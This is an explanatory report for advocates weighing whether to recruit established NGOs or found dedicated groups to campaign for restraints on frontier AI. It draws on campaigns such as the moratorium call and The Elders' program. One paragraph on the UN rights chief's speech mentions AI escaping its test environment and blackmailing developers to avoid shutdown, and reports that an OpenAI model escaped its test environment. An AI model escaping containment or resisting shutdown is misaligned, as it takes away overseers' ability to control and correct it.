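# Persuading established NGOs or founding new groups to campaign on frontier AI

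## The choice and the organizations involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Frontier AI risk is the danger that such systems cause very large harm, including loss of human control over them and human extinction. In September 2026, presidents pressed for stronger controls on AI at the United Nations General Assembly, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council, as Aguirre (2026) recounted in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

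People who want governments to restrain frontier AI need organizations that will campaign for it. They can persuade established NGOs to do this or found dedicated organizations. An established NGO is a non-governmental organization that had its own mandate, members or donors before it worked on frontier AI risk. A dedicated organization is one whose main purpose is to reduce frontier AI risk or similar extreme risks from technology.

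### What campaigners ask for

The demands differ considerably in how tightly they would restrict AI companies. Transparency laws are at the mild end, since they mainly require companies to disclose how they handle the dangers. For example, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

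More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for slowing AI development, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Licensing goes further, because a company would need approval before it builds or releases a system. In September 2026, Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to require licenses. He also wanted criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Other campaigners want red lines, which are binding international limits on what AI systems may do. More than 90 organizations support the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which launched during the General Assembly session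 that opened in 2025.

A moratorium, or pause, is a halt to developing or deploying certain AI systems until stated conditions hold. In its March 2026 charter, PauseAI Global (2026) asked for a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) had instead set the threshold at systems more powerful than GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that the leading systems have long since surpassed.

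Other campaigns call for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* is a campaign to stop anyone, anywhere, from building AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Such a ban would affect less of what companies sell today than a pause would, even though it sounds harsher, because nobody has yet built such a system. A ban can also be a moratorium in practice. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' petition, *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, along with strong public support. Which systems a halt covers and what would end it are therefore more useful for comparing these demands than whether they are called bans or pauses.

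### The two routes and six organizations

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is the oldest of the three dedicated organizations discussed here. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe, according to the note beneath Aguirre's statement. It does policy research, makes grants and runs public campaigns, and it works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI.

ControlAI concentrates on legislators. By its own count, it has briefed more than 400 in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It also helps members of the public write to their representatives.

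PauseAI is a largely volunteer protest movement. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* lists chapter leaders in a dozen countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Germany and the US.

Established NGOs come to frontier AI from work on other issues. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group that works on freedom of expression, access to information and digital rights, was among the signatories of the September 2026 call for a moratorium on frontier AI (Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*, 2026).

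The American Federation of Teachers is a US labor union. Its president, Randi Weingarten, has said that warnings about rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. The union signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did all three dedicated organizations.

Irreplaceable's page for its October 20, 2026 protest, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists the US environmental group Food & Water Watch as a partner. Some signs at the San Francisco rally that day read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", a complaint much closer to an environmental group's daily work than human extinction is.

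Irreplaceable, which organized that walkout, falls between the two options because it is a new group with established groups behind it. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded it in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). It expresses a wider anger about AI, and frontier AI risk is only one part of that.

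### Depth of adoption

Issue adoption is an established NGO's decision to make a new problem part of its own work. Adoption has four levels of depth.

| Step | What the organization commits |
| --- | --- |
| Public mention | A few sentences from a leader or spokesperson |
| Signature | Its name under a joint text, usually after some internal approval |
| Paid staff time | Part of at least one employee's job, and so a line in the budget |
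| Leading a campaign | Staff, money and reputation behind a demand that it pursues in its own name |

In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the US digital rights group Fight for the Future, publicly accepted that AI is dangerous and asked Congress to regulate it strictly. Greer also warned against rules that would undermine open source models or entrench the largest firms. Greer did not endorse the pause that the heads of AI companies were calling for that week, so it would be wrong to list the group as a supporter of a moratorium.

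Media Rights Agenda has gone no further than adding its signature. Ekō, an online campaigning group, has done somewhat more. It signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration and also runs the Stop the Race to Replace Humans petition, which takes at least some staff work.

Paid staff time is harder to classify, because an organization can spend a lot of it on AI and none on frontier AI risk. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the largest US union federation, signed the declaration. It also helps produce a series of policy briefs, including the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. The staff time spent on that work goes toward helping workers whose employers introduce AI. It is good evidence that the labor movement has taken up AI as a workplace issue, but weak evidence that it has taken up the risk of losing control of AI.

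The same caution applies to groups that lead. The climate protest group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK organized a march of hundreds of people through London on December 5, 2026, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Organizing a march takes much more commitment than signing a letter. But the marchers wanted both AI regulation and a halt to data center expansion, and it isn't clear how much of the effort went to frontier AI risk.

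A signature and a staffed campaign should not count equally, because a campaign takes far more work. If signing a joint text takes an NGO five hours, for reading it, consulting colleagues and getting the director's approval, sixty signatures take 300 hours, or about two months for one full-time employee. A campaign with three full-time staff at 1,700 hours each takes 5,100 hours in a year, 17 times as many. These figures are assumptions, but no plausible change to them would make the two totals equal.

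A signature shows officials that concern extends beyond the AI field, and it can open a conversation about doing more, but it doesn't oblige the signatory to lobby a minister or bring its members onto the street. Irreplaceable listed 22 partner organizations for its October walkout, and there were rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. One small rally is little evidence about the others, but it is a reason to ask what each listed partner has agreed to do.

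### Five tests for comparing the routes

A messenger is credible if the people who must act believe it. Credibility depends on the audience as well as the messenger, so the same organization can have plenty with one legislator and none with another.

Speed here means the time between deciding to campaign and putting real pressure on a decision-maker. For a new group, that time includes raising money and hiring staff. An established NGO already has staff, but its leaders, board or members may have to approve the new work first.

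Message control is the power to decide what a campaign says and demands, and to change it. Being able to change it matters because AI keeps advancing. PauseAI could replace its GPT-4 threshold with newer wording on its own, whereas sixty signatories of a joint text would have to agree on every edit.

Goal dilution is the weakening or replacement of a campaign's original demand as partners, members or funders add their own. It overlaps with message control but differs from it, because a group with complete control of its message can still soften its demand to please a donor, and the original demand may survive even when a partner does the drafting.

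Reach means members, offices and access to people in power, and an organization may have some of these without the others. ControlAI has met hundreds of lawmakers, though its campaign is only a few years old. A teachers' union has members in many electoral districts, but most of those members have never met a minister. A fair comparison has to specify which kind of reach a campaign needs, and that depends on what the campaign is asking for.

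### Matching the demand to the kind of power

Few legislators can draft the technical parts of an AI law unaided, such as which models it covers, what counts as a reportable incident and who checks the reports, so these laws depend on experts having access to lawmakers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits specialists working quietly with officials for the transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and for testing requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024. But such gains can be undone, as when the Trump administration rescinded the order.

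Expertise alone is rarely enough to pass a contested bill, meaning one that a well-funded opponent wants to defeat. In August 2025, Transformer reported that a network of political committees called Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million to back candidates who favor the AI industry's agenda and oppose those who do not. A politician facing such opposition needs to know that voters will reward a vote for restraint. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its campaigners but told them she could not act without public support. The anecdote is PauseAI's own and supports its case for funding. Still, Wiblin (2026) similarly reports in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast but do not yet consider the issue extremely important. To pass a contested bill, then, a campaign needs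 people in the right districts who care enough about the issue to let it affect their vote.

Campaigning for a treaty requires a multinational network. PauseAI's argument for a treaty was that no country or company will halt its training runs for long while rivals continue, so a lasting pause has to be global. But each government decides for itself, under pressure from its own press, allies and voters. A campaign that is strong in Washington but absent from Paris, Nairobi and Delhi can do little to influence the French, Kenyan and Indian governments.

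The effort to regulate autonomous weapons gives an idea of the scale of such a campaign. In September 2026 ministers called for treaty negotiations at a forum in New York cosponsored by six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Future of Life Institute and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Two months later, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules. They left open whether the rules would be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

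Many campaigns need more than one of these kinds of power, and the mix changes over time. A transparency bill may begin with specialists drafting it and become a fight over votes once companies spend money opposing it. A moratorium needs experts to define what must stop, voters to make a government propose it, and allies in other countries to sustain it.

### The position in December 2026

Established groups have begun to act on AI. The September moratorium call had more than 60 signatories, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Three weeks earlier, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. But unions are split, because data centers bring construction work while AI threatens other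 jobs, according to Bomey (2026) in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*. Dedicated groups have also multiplied. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) compiled a roundup of the grassroots ones alone and argued that they were badly short of money. PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on November 21, by Mills's account.

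## Judging whether an established group will take up the issue

An advocate can easily spend a year trying to win over one established NGO. A week of research beforehand takes about 2% of that time, and most of the useful evidence is public.

### What to check

| Item | Where to look | Encouraging | Discouraging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Statutes, strategic plan | An existing aim supports the specific demand | Only AI's side effects fall within its aims |
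| Donors and members | Accounts, list of funders, conference resolutions | Unrestricted money; members who raise AI themselves | Grants tied to other projects; members who gain from AI investment |
| Past statements on AI | Press releases, joint letters | Support for binding limits on AI systems | Criticism of extinction talk, or of treaties |
| Technical staff | Staff page, publications | Someone who can assess a company's safety claims | Nobody who works on AI |
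| Allies | Signatory lists, coalition memberships | A group it often follows has already moved | Its usual partners back a rival text |

A group's mandate should support the demand itself, not merely touch on AI. An environmental group that objects to data centers' water use has a good reason to campaign against AI companies, but a company could meet that objection by building where water is plentiful. A human rights group is a better fit for a moratorium campaign, because losing control of AI would threaten the right to life. On September 14, 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said AI endangered the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security, and that the risks were "not hypothetical", according to la diaria's *ONU alerta que la carrera por la IA pone en riesgo* (2026).

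Whether a group will take up an issue also depends on where it is in its planning cycle. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that works on internet access and rights, has a strategic plan for 2024 to 2027. An advocate who wants APC to commit staff to new work has a better chance while it is drafting the next plan than in the middle of this one.

Donors can keep a group from taking up the issue even when its leaders agree with the case for doing so. Many grants pay for named projects, so a director may accept the argument and still have nobody free to work on it. Fight for the Future, the US digital rights group, posts its financial statements and a list of supporters on its website, and APC has a page on its funders, so an advocate can check their funding before the first meeting. A group's members can also limit what it campaigns for. Some unions,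 for example, have members who build data centers. The Global Network Initiative, which brings rights groups together with technology companies, academics and investors, would struggle to agree on a demand that some of its own members stop selling products.

An advocate can probably learn the most for the least effort from a group's past statements, provided that the advocate separates accepting the danger from accepting the remedy. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group, signed the September 2026 moratorium call. A year earlier, its executive director, Edetaen Ojo, had endorsed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* both personally and for the organization, according to the group's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* (2025). Anyone who had read that announcement would have put the group near the top of a list of candidates. This is only one case,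 though, and an advocate would also want to know how many endorsers of the 2025 call declined to go further.

A group needs technical staff less for signing a statement than for campaigning beyond that. Its director can decide from a two-page text that companies shouldn't choose how much danger the public accepts. But legislators will ask anyone lobbying for a moratorium which models it covers and how an inspector would know that a company had stopped. An organization dedicated to AI can lend that expertise, so lacking an engineer is a poor reason to rule a group out. But the advocate should expect to keep supplying that help.

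Research on how NGOs choose issues suggests giving a lot of weight to a group's allies. For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (International Organization, 2014), Charli Carpenter and colleagues held focus groups with 43 practitioners from the human security network, a loose set of organizations that work on subjects such as arms control, human rights and humanitarian aid. They asked why leading organizations take up some problems and ignore others, and had participants assess specific candidate issues. Participants named five sets of factors: the qualities of whoever proposes the issue, the qualities of the organization considering it, the wider political context, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. When they assessed particular issues, they cited the last two much more consistently than the others.

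Carpenter and colleagues focused especially on gatekeepers, the leading NGOs whose decision to adopt or ignore an issue strongly affects whether others in their network follow. They argued that relations within a network shape how gatekeepers see both an issue and the people promoting it. An advocate should therefore find out which groups a candidate listens to, and may do better to approach those first. The study is of limited use for forecasting. It relies on practitioners' accounts of how they and their colleagues choose, which may be inaccurate, and it doesn't measure how often groups with a given profile take up an issue. It also predates the campaign on frontier AI.

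### From the 2023 summit to September 2026

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit focused on frontier AI. Civil society participants responded in a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, urging governments to prioritize regulation that addressed well-established harms. Their examples included software that affects workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in migration control and schools.

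At the time, a campaigner for a pause would have rated those groups as unlikely to take up the issue. They worked on harms that had already happened, and they and their allies had just signed a public statement on which problems should come first. Many of them saw frontier AI risk as competing with their own issues for governments' attention.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the July 2026 statement in which AI company employees asked the US government for tools to slow development (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same week that he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

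Türk then described the issue in terms that rights groups use every day. On September 7 he told the UN Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He also complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over it, as Stanciuc reported. He considered a system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. An OpenAI model had already escaped its test environment in July. Türk asked for independent verification of AI safety, and for assessments of AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

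A week later he wrote to governments and AI developers. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he warned them of "unprecedented risks". According to CR Hoy's *ONU pide una “acción urgente” para frenar la IA* (2026), he said the world was on the verge of an irreversible change that would also affect future generations. The Human Rights Council can't compel any government to act. But a rights group whose board doubts that frontier AI belongs in its mandate can now cite the UN's most senior human rights official.

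The companies' calls were harder for NGOs to use. In Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), issued on the day of Türk's letter, Evan Greer described unregulated AI as an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", but did not want the companies' leaders to write the law. On the checklist, the group has a suitable mandate and has publicly accepted the danger, but its concern for open source models could lead it to oppose a broad moratorium. An advocate should ask about that concern early, since more evidence of danger would not remove it.

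Other advocates were more hostile to the companies. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and noted pushback from competitors, governments and advocates. Quoting a chief executive may therefore persuade one NGO that the danger is real and convince another that the whole subject is a sales pitch. It's safer to find out how a group views the companies before quoting their executives.

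### The moratorium call of September 29

On September 29 a group of civil society organizations called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. In the text that Media Rights Agenda published, they defined frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous AI models" that could cause severe or widespread harm to humans. This definition could include weaker models that act autonomously, as well as the most capable systems at a given time.

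The signatories gave extinction only one sentence, noting that experts warn of an existential threat, then turned to fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth. They treated the companies' support for slowing down as a significant admission, and argued that a few private companies should not determine "what level of danger the public should accept". Türk had made a similar complaint about concentrated power. Groups used to holding corporations to account probably find that argument for a moratorium much easier to support than one based on a forecast about superintelligence.

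Their three demands and five conditions include some things that dedicated organizations already wanted and others that those organizations had not made central to their campaigns. The comparison below uses PauseAI's proposed pause, Aguirre's licensing and liability rules, and two public statements. The first statement is the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety, reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The second is the Center for AI Safety's pledge for a global slowdown through international agreements, on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*.

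| Text of September 29 | Match with dedicated groups' main demands |
| --- | --- |
| Demand: governments impose a global moratorium and start negotiating a binding agreement | Matches PauseAI, and close to the Center for AI Safety's slowdown |
| Demand: companies immediately stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI | Partial: a ban on superintelligence would leave current products on sale |
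| Demand: investors pause financing, disclose their exposure and press companies to stop | Added |
| Condition: independent assessment and certification before release, with containment and shutdown mechanisms | Matches Aguirre's licensing; the human rights standards are an addition |
| Condition: companies disclose safety spending, serious incidents, risks and failed tests | Partial: resembles existing transparency laws, but works here as a condition for ending a halt |
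| Condition: human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability | Partial: Aguirre also wants criminal liability for executives; the due diligence is an addition |
| Condition: a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some recursive self-improvement | Matches Aguirre and the campaign for red lines |
| Condition: strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance | Added |

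Most of the text overlaps at least partly with what dedicated organizations want, but the additions matter because the signatories want the moratorium to last until all five conditions hold. Suppose developers could show that their most powerful systems were safe, while governments had not yet agreed on rules for AI in hospitals. Many supporters of a safety pause would then be ready to end it, but the moratorium would continue under the September text.

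The call had more than 60 signatories, but the Business and Human Rights Centre counts organizations and experts together, so the number of organizations may be well below 60. The signatories included members of IFEX, a network of free expression groups, and other national, regional and international bodies. They described their fields as digital rights, labor rights, corporate accountability, gender justice, racial justice, education, environmental justice and civil liberties. The list doesn't include humanitarian relief, development or disarmament.

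An advocate should first check the signatory list for Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Greenpeace and Oxfam, because the total number of signatories doesn't show whether any of these gatekeepers signed. Each has the size and standing to bring other groups along, so if one signed, it's worth asking its partners next. If one didn't sign, it may have refused, missed the deadline or never received the text, and only a refusal is a reason to give up.

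Media Rights Agenda joined together with other IFEX members, which fits the view that groups move with their allies. But it had also endorsed the red lines earlier, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The wider timing is also hard to interpret, because Türk's speech, the companies' statements and the July incident all came within about three months of the call, and any of them could have persuaded a hesitant director. The statements of 2023 and 2026 don't show that particular groups changed their minds either, since an advocate would need to find the same name on both to show that.

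The next day, the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, carried an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. The title uses much stronger language than the joint call, a sign that at least one established rights organization is no longer embarrassed to publish pieces about extinction, though publishing an opinion piece doesn't commit it to a campaign.

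Other rights groups took a different approach in an open letter published on October 2 by a project led by the Global Network Initiative and a research center at National Law University Delhi. The letter's 80 endorsers preferred several overlapping initiatives to "a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator", according to APC's *MAP-AI Open Letter*. They welcomed the new attention to AI's risks but wanted it to strengthen, not displace, attention to long-documented harms such as discrimination and the exploitation of data workers. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026), a comparison of four such letters, reports that this one had 84 signatories by November, mostly from the global majority.

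An organization could consistently sign both texts, because a temporary halt could be followed by many kinds of institutions. Even so, if a group endorsed only the October letter, an advocate can tell that it wants regulation based on international human rights law, with open processes that aren't cut short because of urgency. Such a group would probably respond badly to a request to support an emergency treaty, but it might be open to supporting independent oversight.

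### AI issues that were easier to adopt

Established groups have had less trouble with AI issues that resemble their existing work. In APC's *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, published on June 17, 2026, organizations and individuals opposed the military use of AI. They warned that using AI in decisions leading to a strike was speeding up attacks and could make violations of humanitarian law easier. Lawyers and researchers at these groups already investigate attacks on civilians, and some NGOs have campaigned against killer robots for more than a decade. They could treat AI as a new cause of violations they already investigate.

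Children's groups did something similar in July, when more than 50 organizations and experts asked governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children, just before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, coordinated the statement, according to Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026). Save the Children could join by accepting that AI affects children and that governments should protect them, without deciding whether AI might escape human control.

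The July statement and the September call had about the same number of supporters, so they give no evidence that a moratorium attracts far fewer signatures. A difference is more likely to appear after a group has signed. A children's charity that signs a statement on children has staff who can raise the subject in meetings they already hold with ministers. If it signs a moratorium call, someone has to learn a new field and defend a demand that may seem unrelated to the charity's purpose.

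The Elders, the group of former leaders, show how an established organization can address catastrophic risks from AI alongside its other harms. Their declaration on AI called for urgent action on peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and environmental sustainability. It included biological, chemical and nuclear risks that "could be catastrophic", as well as surveillance and data centers' use of water. An advocate could build on the group's concern about catastrophic risks without asking it to drop the other issues.

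### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many NGOs will object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming today. This objection has a reasonable basis, because politicians have limited time and a company may prefer discussing hypothetical future systems to discussing its legal responsibility for current products. Critics can point to the 2023 summit, an international meeting that the government organized around frontier AI while many ordinary uses of AI remained poorly regulated.

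Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different kinds of harm.

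Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate ones. So an NGO that adds a warning about extinction to its material has little reason to fear that readers will stop caring about discrimination or misinformation. It also has good reason to keep covering those subjects, because participants were much more worried overall about immediate harms than existential risks.

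The experiments don't settle the objection for an NGO's director. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's responses to headlines, and did not study how newspapers, legislators or foundations divide their resources over several years. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a policy officer who spends Tuesday on a moratorium can't spend it on biased welfare software, and a parliament's committee time is limited in the same way. If a director raises the question of staff time, the advocate should offer to find money for an additional post or propose a demand that serves both purposes. For instance, independent testing with public reporting of failures could reveal discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities.

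### Signs that a group will stop at a signature

A group that signs a letter will probably do no more if its director approved the text personally and no employee is responsible for following up. Small organizations often work this way, however sincere they are. Media Rights Agenda has signed twice, so it is an excellent contact for an advocate who needs a Nigerian signatory for the next letter. An advocate who needs a lobbyist in Abuja would have to ask what a staffed campaign would cost and who would pay.

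It's also a bad sign if a group never mentions the demand to its own supporters. The online campaigning group Ekō has asked people to sign the Stop the Race to Replace Humans petition, which aims to deliver one million signatures to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives. Avaaz, another online campaigning network, started its own AI campaign in September 2026 (Avaaz, *Por una IA al servicio de la humanidad*, 2026). Both are using their mailing lists and reputations for these campaigns. A group commits much less when it issues a press release that repeats a joint statement and then disappears from its news page.

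The group's other AI work may reveal a less obvious limit on what it will campaign for. If it has signed a call for a moratorium but asks ministers only for rules on facial recognition, its lobbyists have probably not adopted the moratorium as a goal. If it has signed several AI statements with incompatible remedies, its lobbyists have probably not adopted those either, and the group may just want to be present wherever people are discussing AI.

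The easiest test is to ask the group to do something small beyond signing a joint letter. An advocate could ask it to name a contact for the issue, put the demand in its next newsletter, or raise the demand at an already scheduled meeting with a legislator. None of these should take more than a few hours. If the group puts off all of them for two or three months, the advocate should keep the group on the list for joint letters and spend the rest of the year elsewhere.

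## Persuading an established group: the steps and the time they take

An advocate who wants an established group to run its own program on AI should plan for two or three years of work. The Elders took about 29 months between calling AI an existential threat and approving a program on it. A letter of support can come much sooner. SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, endorsed a California AI safety bill about seven months after the bill was introduced. Few attempts have such clear dates, so these figures are only a rough guide.

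Persuading an established group involves five steps. The advocate finds someone inside the group who will argue for the issue, connects the issue to the group's mandate, supplies expertise, asks for a small commitment, and then helps fund or staff a larger one. The steps can overlap, and a group that already works on AI may need only the last two.

### From the first contact to a staffed commitment

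The first contact can be a leader or a member of staff. A leader can commit the group's name but is usually busy, and may leave office before the work is done. Policy officers can rarely commit anything, but they often write the papers leaders read before deciding. At The Elders, about two dozen staff do the research and recommend where to focus, but the twelve members set the priorities together at two meetings a year, according to Claire Ireland, the group's director of programs, in *Interview with Claire Ireland (The Elders)* (Manocha, 2024).

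An advocate who doesn't know a leader personally should start with the staff, because they know which meeting could take up the issue and what its members are likely to object to. The advocate will also need a leader to speak for the issue in that meeting. If the contact is friendly after several conversations but can't name a suitable meeting or a sympathetic decision-maker, the approach is failing. In a union, an elected officer can approve a letter quickly, while a resolution from the members takes longer but gives the next officer a reason to continue.

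The advocate can then present frontier AI either as a new cause of a harm the group already fights or as a new problem that deserves its own place in the strategy. The first approach is easier to approve, and staff can start on it with the money they have. The Elders began this way. Ireland said their members doubted that they had a comparative advantage on AI, so the staff looked at how AI might affect the existing programs, particularly the one on nuclear weapons.

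With this framing, a group may take up only the part it recognizes. A disarmament group could keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions while companies kept building systems that nobody can control. If the group's draft demand would leave frontier AI development untouched, the advocate should point that out before the group publishes it. Arguing for AI as a separate problem takes longer, but it's worth the effort when the group is about to write a new strategy.

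A proposal can be too specific or too vague, and The Elders have made both mistakes. In 2023 they set out to secure a global health threats council, then realized halfway through the year that the discussions were heading in a different direction. Their goals on climate finance were so vague that they couldn't tell afterwards whether they had contributed anything. An advocate could therefore be firm about the outcome, such as stopping companies from training systems they can't control, and flexible about whether a treaty or a licensing law achieves it.

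Most established groups will also need technical help. The advocate's own specialists are available at once and understand the demand, but a group that relies on them may seem to be speaking for the advocate. Ireland told Manocha that association with lobbying organizations challenges The Elders' credibility. An independent academic avoids that problem but may disagree with the demand in front of the people the advocate is trying to persuade. It's best to introduce both and let the group choose. The help isn't working if, after six months, the group's spokespeople still avoid the subject in interviews or forward every question to the advocate.

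A small first request suits most groups. A director can often approve a joint event or a paragraph in a briefing without going to the board, and the insider can later cite it as a precedent. A large request makes more sense when the group is about to settle its strategy or budget, because the next chance may be years away. If a vote is three weeks off, a letter is probably the most anyone can get. The best small requests make the group learn something. Staff who help plan a public event on AI have to read about it and answer their own members' questions, whereas a director can sign a letter in an afternoon. If the requests a group accepts never get larger, it has probably gone as far as it intends to.

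A larger commitment costs money, so the advocate can offer a grant or lend the group a specialist. A grant lets the group hire its own specialist, whom colleagues are more likely to trust, but recruitment is slow and the new employee may not share the advocate's priorities. A borrowed specialist can start almost immediately, but their knowledge leaves with them when the loan ends. The group's funding rules may also limit what it can accept. The Elders, for instance, refuse money from governments because governments are what they are trying to influence. Before paying, a funder should ask how much of the cost the group will cover in the second year. If it will cover none, the funder should judge the work as a temporary project.

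### How long the campaign against autonomous weapons took

The campaign against autonomous weapons, or killer robots, has run long enough to show what happens after an established group agrees to join. It also provides the clearest example here of a stalled approach. Specialists began calling for a ban in 2004 and formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009. Charli Carpenter, whose 2014 study covered how NGOs choose issues, wrote in *The Politics of Advocacy*, published by World Politics Review, that other advocates virtually ignored them.

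Eight years of appeals had produced very little when Human Rights Watch, a gatekeeper among NGOs, published a report in late 2012 calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Within a month, nine well-known organizations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. It launched in London in April 2013 and had 29 member organizations by mid-May, about six months after the report.

Governments moved far more slowly. They began discussing the weapons at the UN, but the campaign described 2017 as a lost year for diplomacy. Dedicated groups were still doing some of the groundwork a decade after the launch. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute advised Costa Rica's government on a regional conference that produced a joint Latin American position in favor of a treaty, according to the institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025). Other regions then held their own conferences. In April 2024 representatives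 of 144 states attended a conference in Vienna, according to the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

Governments agreed to start developing international rules only in November 2026, as The Science Diplomat reported, well over a decade after the campaign's launch.

The specialists had made the case before Human Rights Watch took it up, and Human Rights Watch then attracted groups the specialists hadn't been able to win over. That is a reason to found a small expert group early and put a lot of effort into persuading one gatekeeper, though it gives no reason to expect a large coalition to get quick action from governments.

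One case is weak evidence, especially one that people remember because the campaign took off. Other expert committees may have lobbied for just as long without persuading any gatekeeper, and their timelines are much harder to find. The dates also don't prove that Human Rights Watch caused the surge. Armed drones had become a prominent public issue by 2012, so several of these NGOs may have been close to acting anyway.

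Campaigning on frontier AI is harder in some ways than campaigning against killer robots, and easier in others. The killer robots campaign opposed a category of weapon that didn't exist yet, and it could draw on established weapons law and the example of the landmine ban. AI companies already sell their products to the public and can afford to lobby hard against a halt, and many NGOs had their own views on AI before anyone asked them to support a moratorium. But an advocate today can quote company executives and the UN human rights chief on the danger, which should make the first conversation much easier than ICRAC's were. The pace of government is a bigger problem, because someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years can't wait more than a decade for diplomats to begin drafting.

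### How The Elders took up AI

The Elders, a group Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, are the best-documented case of an established group taking up frontier AI. They moved through all four levels of depth, though not in strict order.

| Date | What happened | Depth reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | A five-year strategy began, with no mention of AI | None |
| May 2023 | The board called uncontrolled AI an existential threat | Public mention |
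| February 2024 | The Elders and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter | Signature |
| 2024 | A one-year project covered AI and three other threats | Paid staff time |
| 2025 | The project ended, and its work moved into other programs | Some staff time |
| October 2025 | The board decided to add a program on AI | Approval for a lasting commitment |
| March 2026 | The Elders published a call to action on AI | Leading a campaign |

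Public events seem to have started the process. In *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*, Ernesto Zedillo, a member and former president of Mexico, recalled that AI had grown more prominent as a threat since the board's previous meeting in October 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter calling for a pause, which more than 33,000 people signed. The Elders' statement cited the Center for AI Safety's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and expressed alarm that company executives were admitting that nobody fully understood their systems. Public campaigning by dedicated organizations had therefore reached The Elders, whether or not anyone had also approached them privately.

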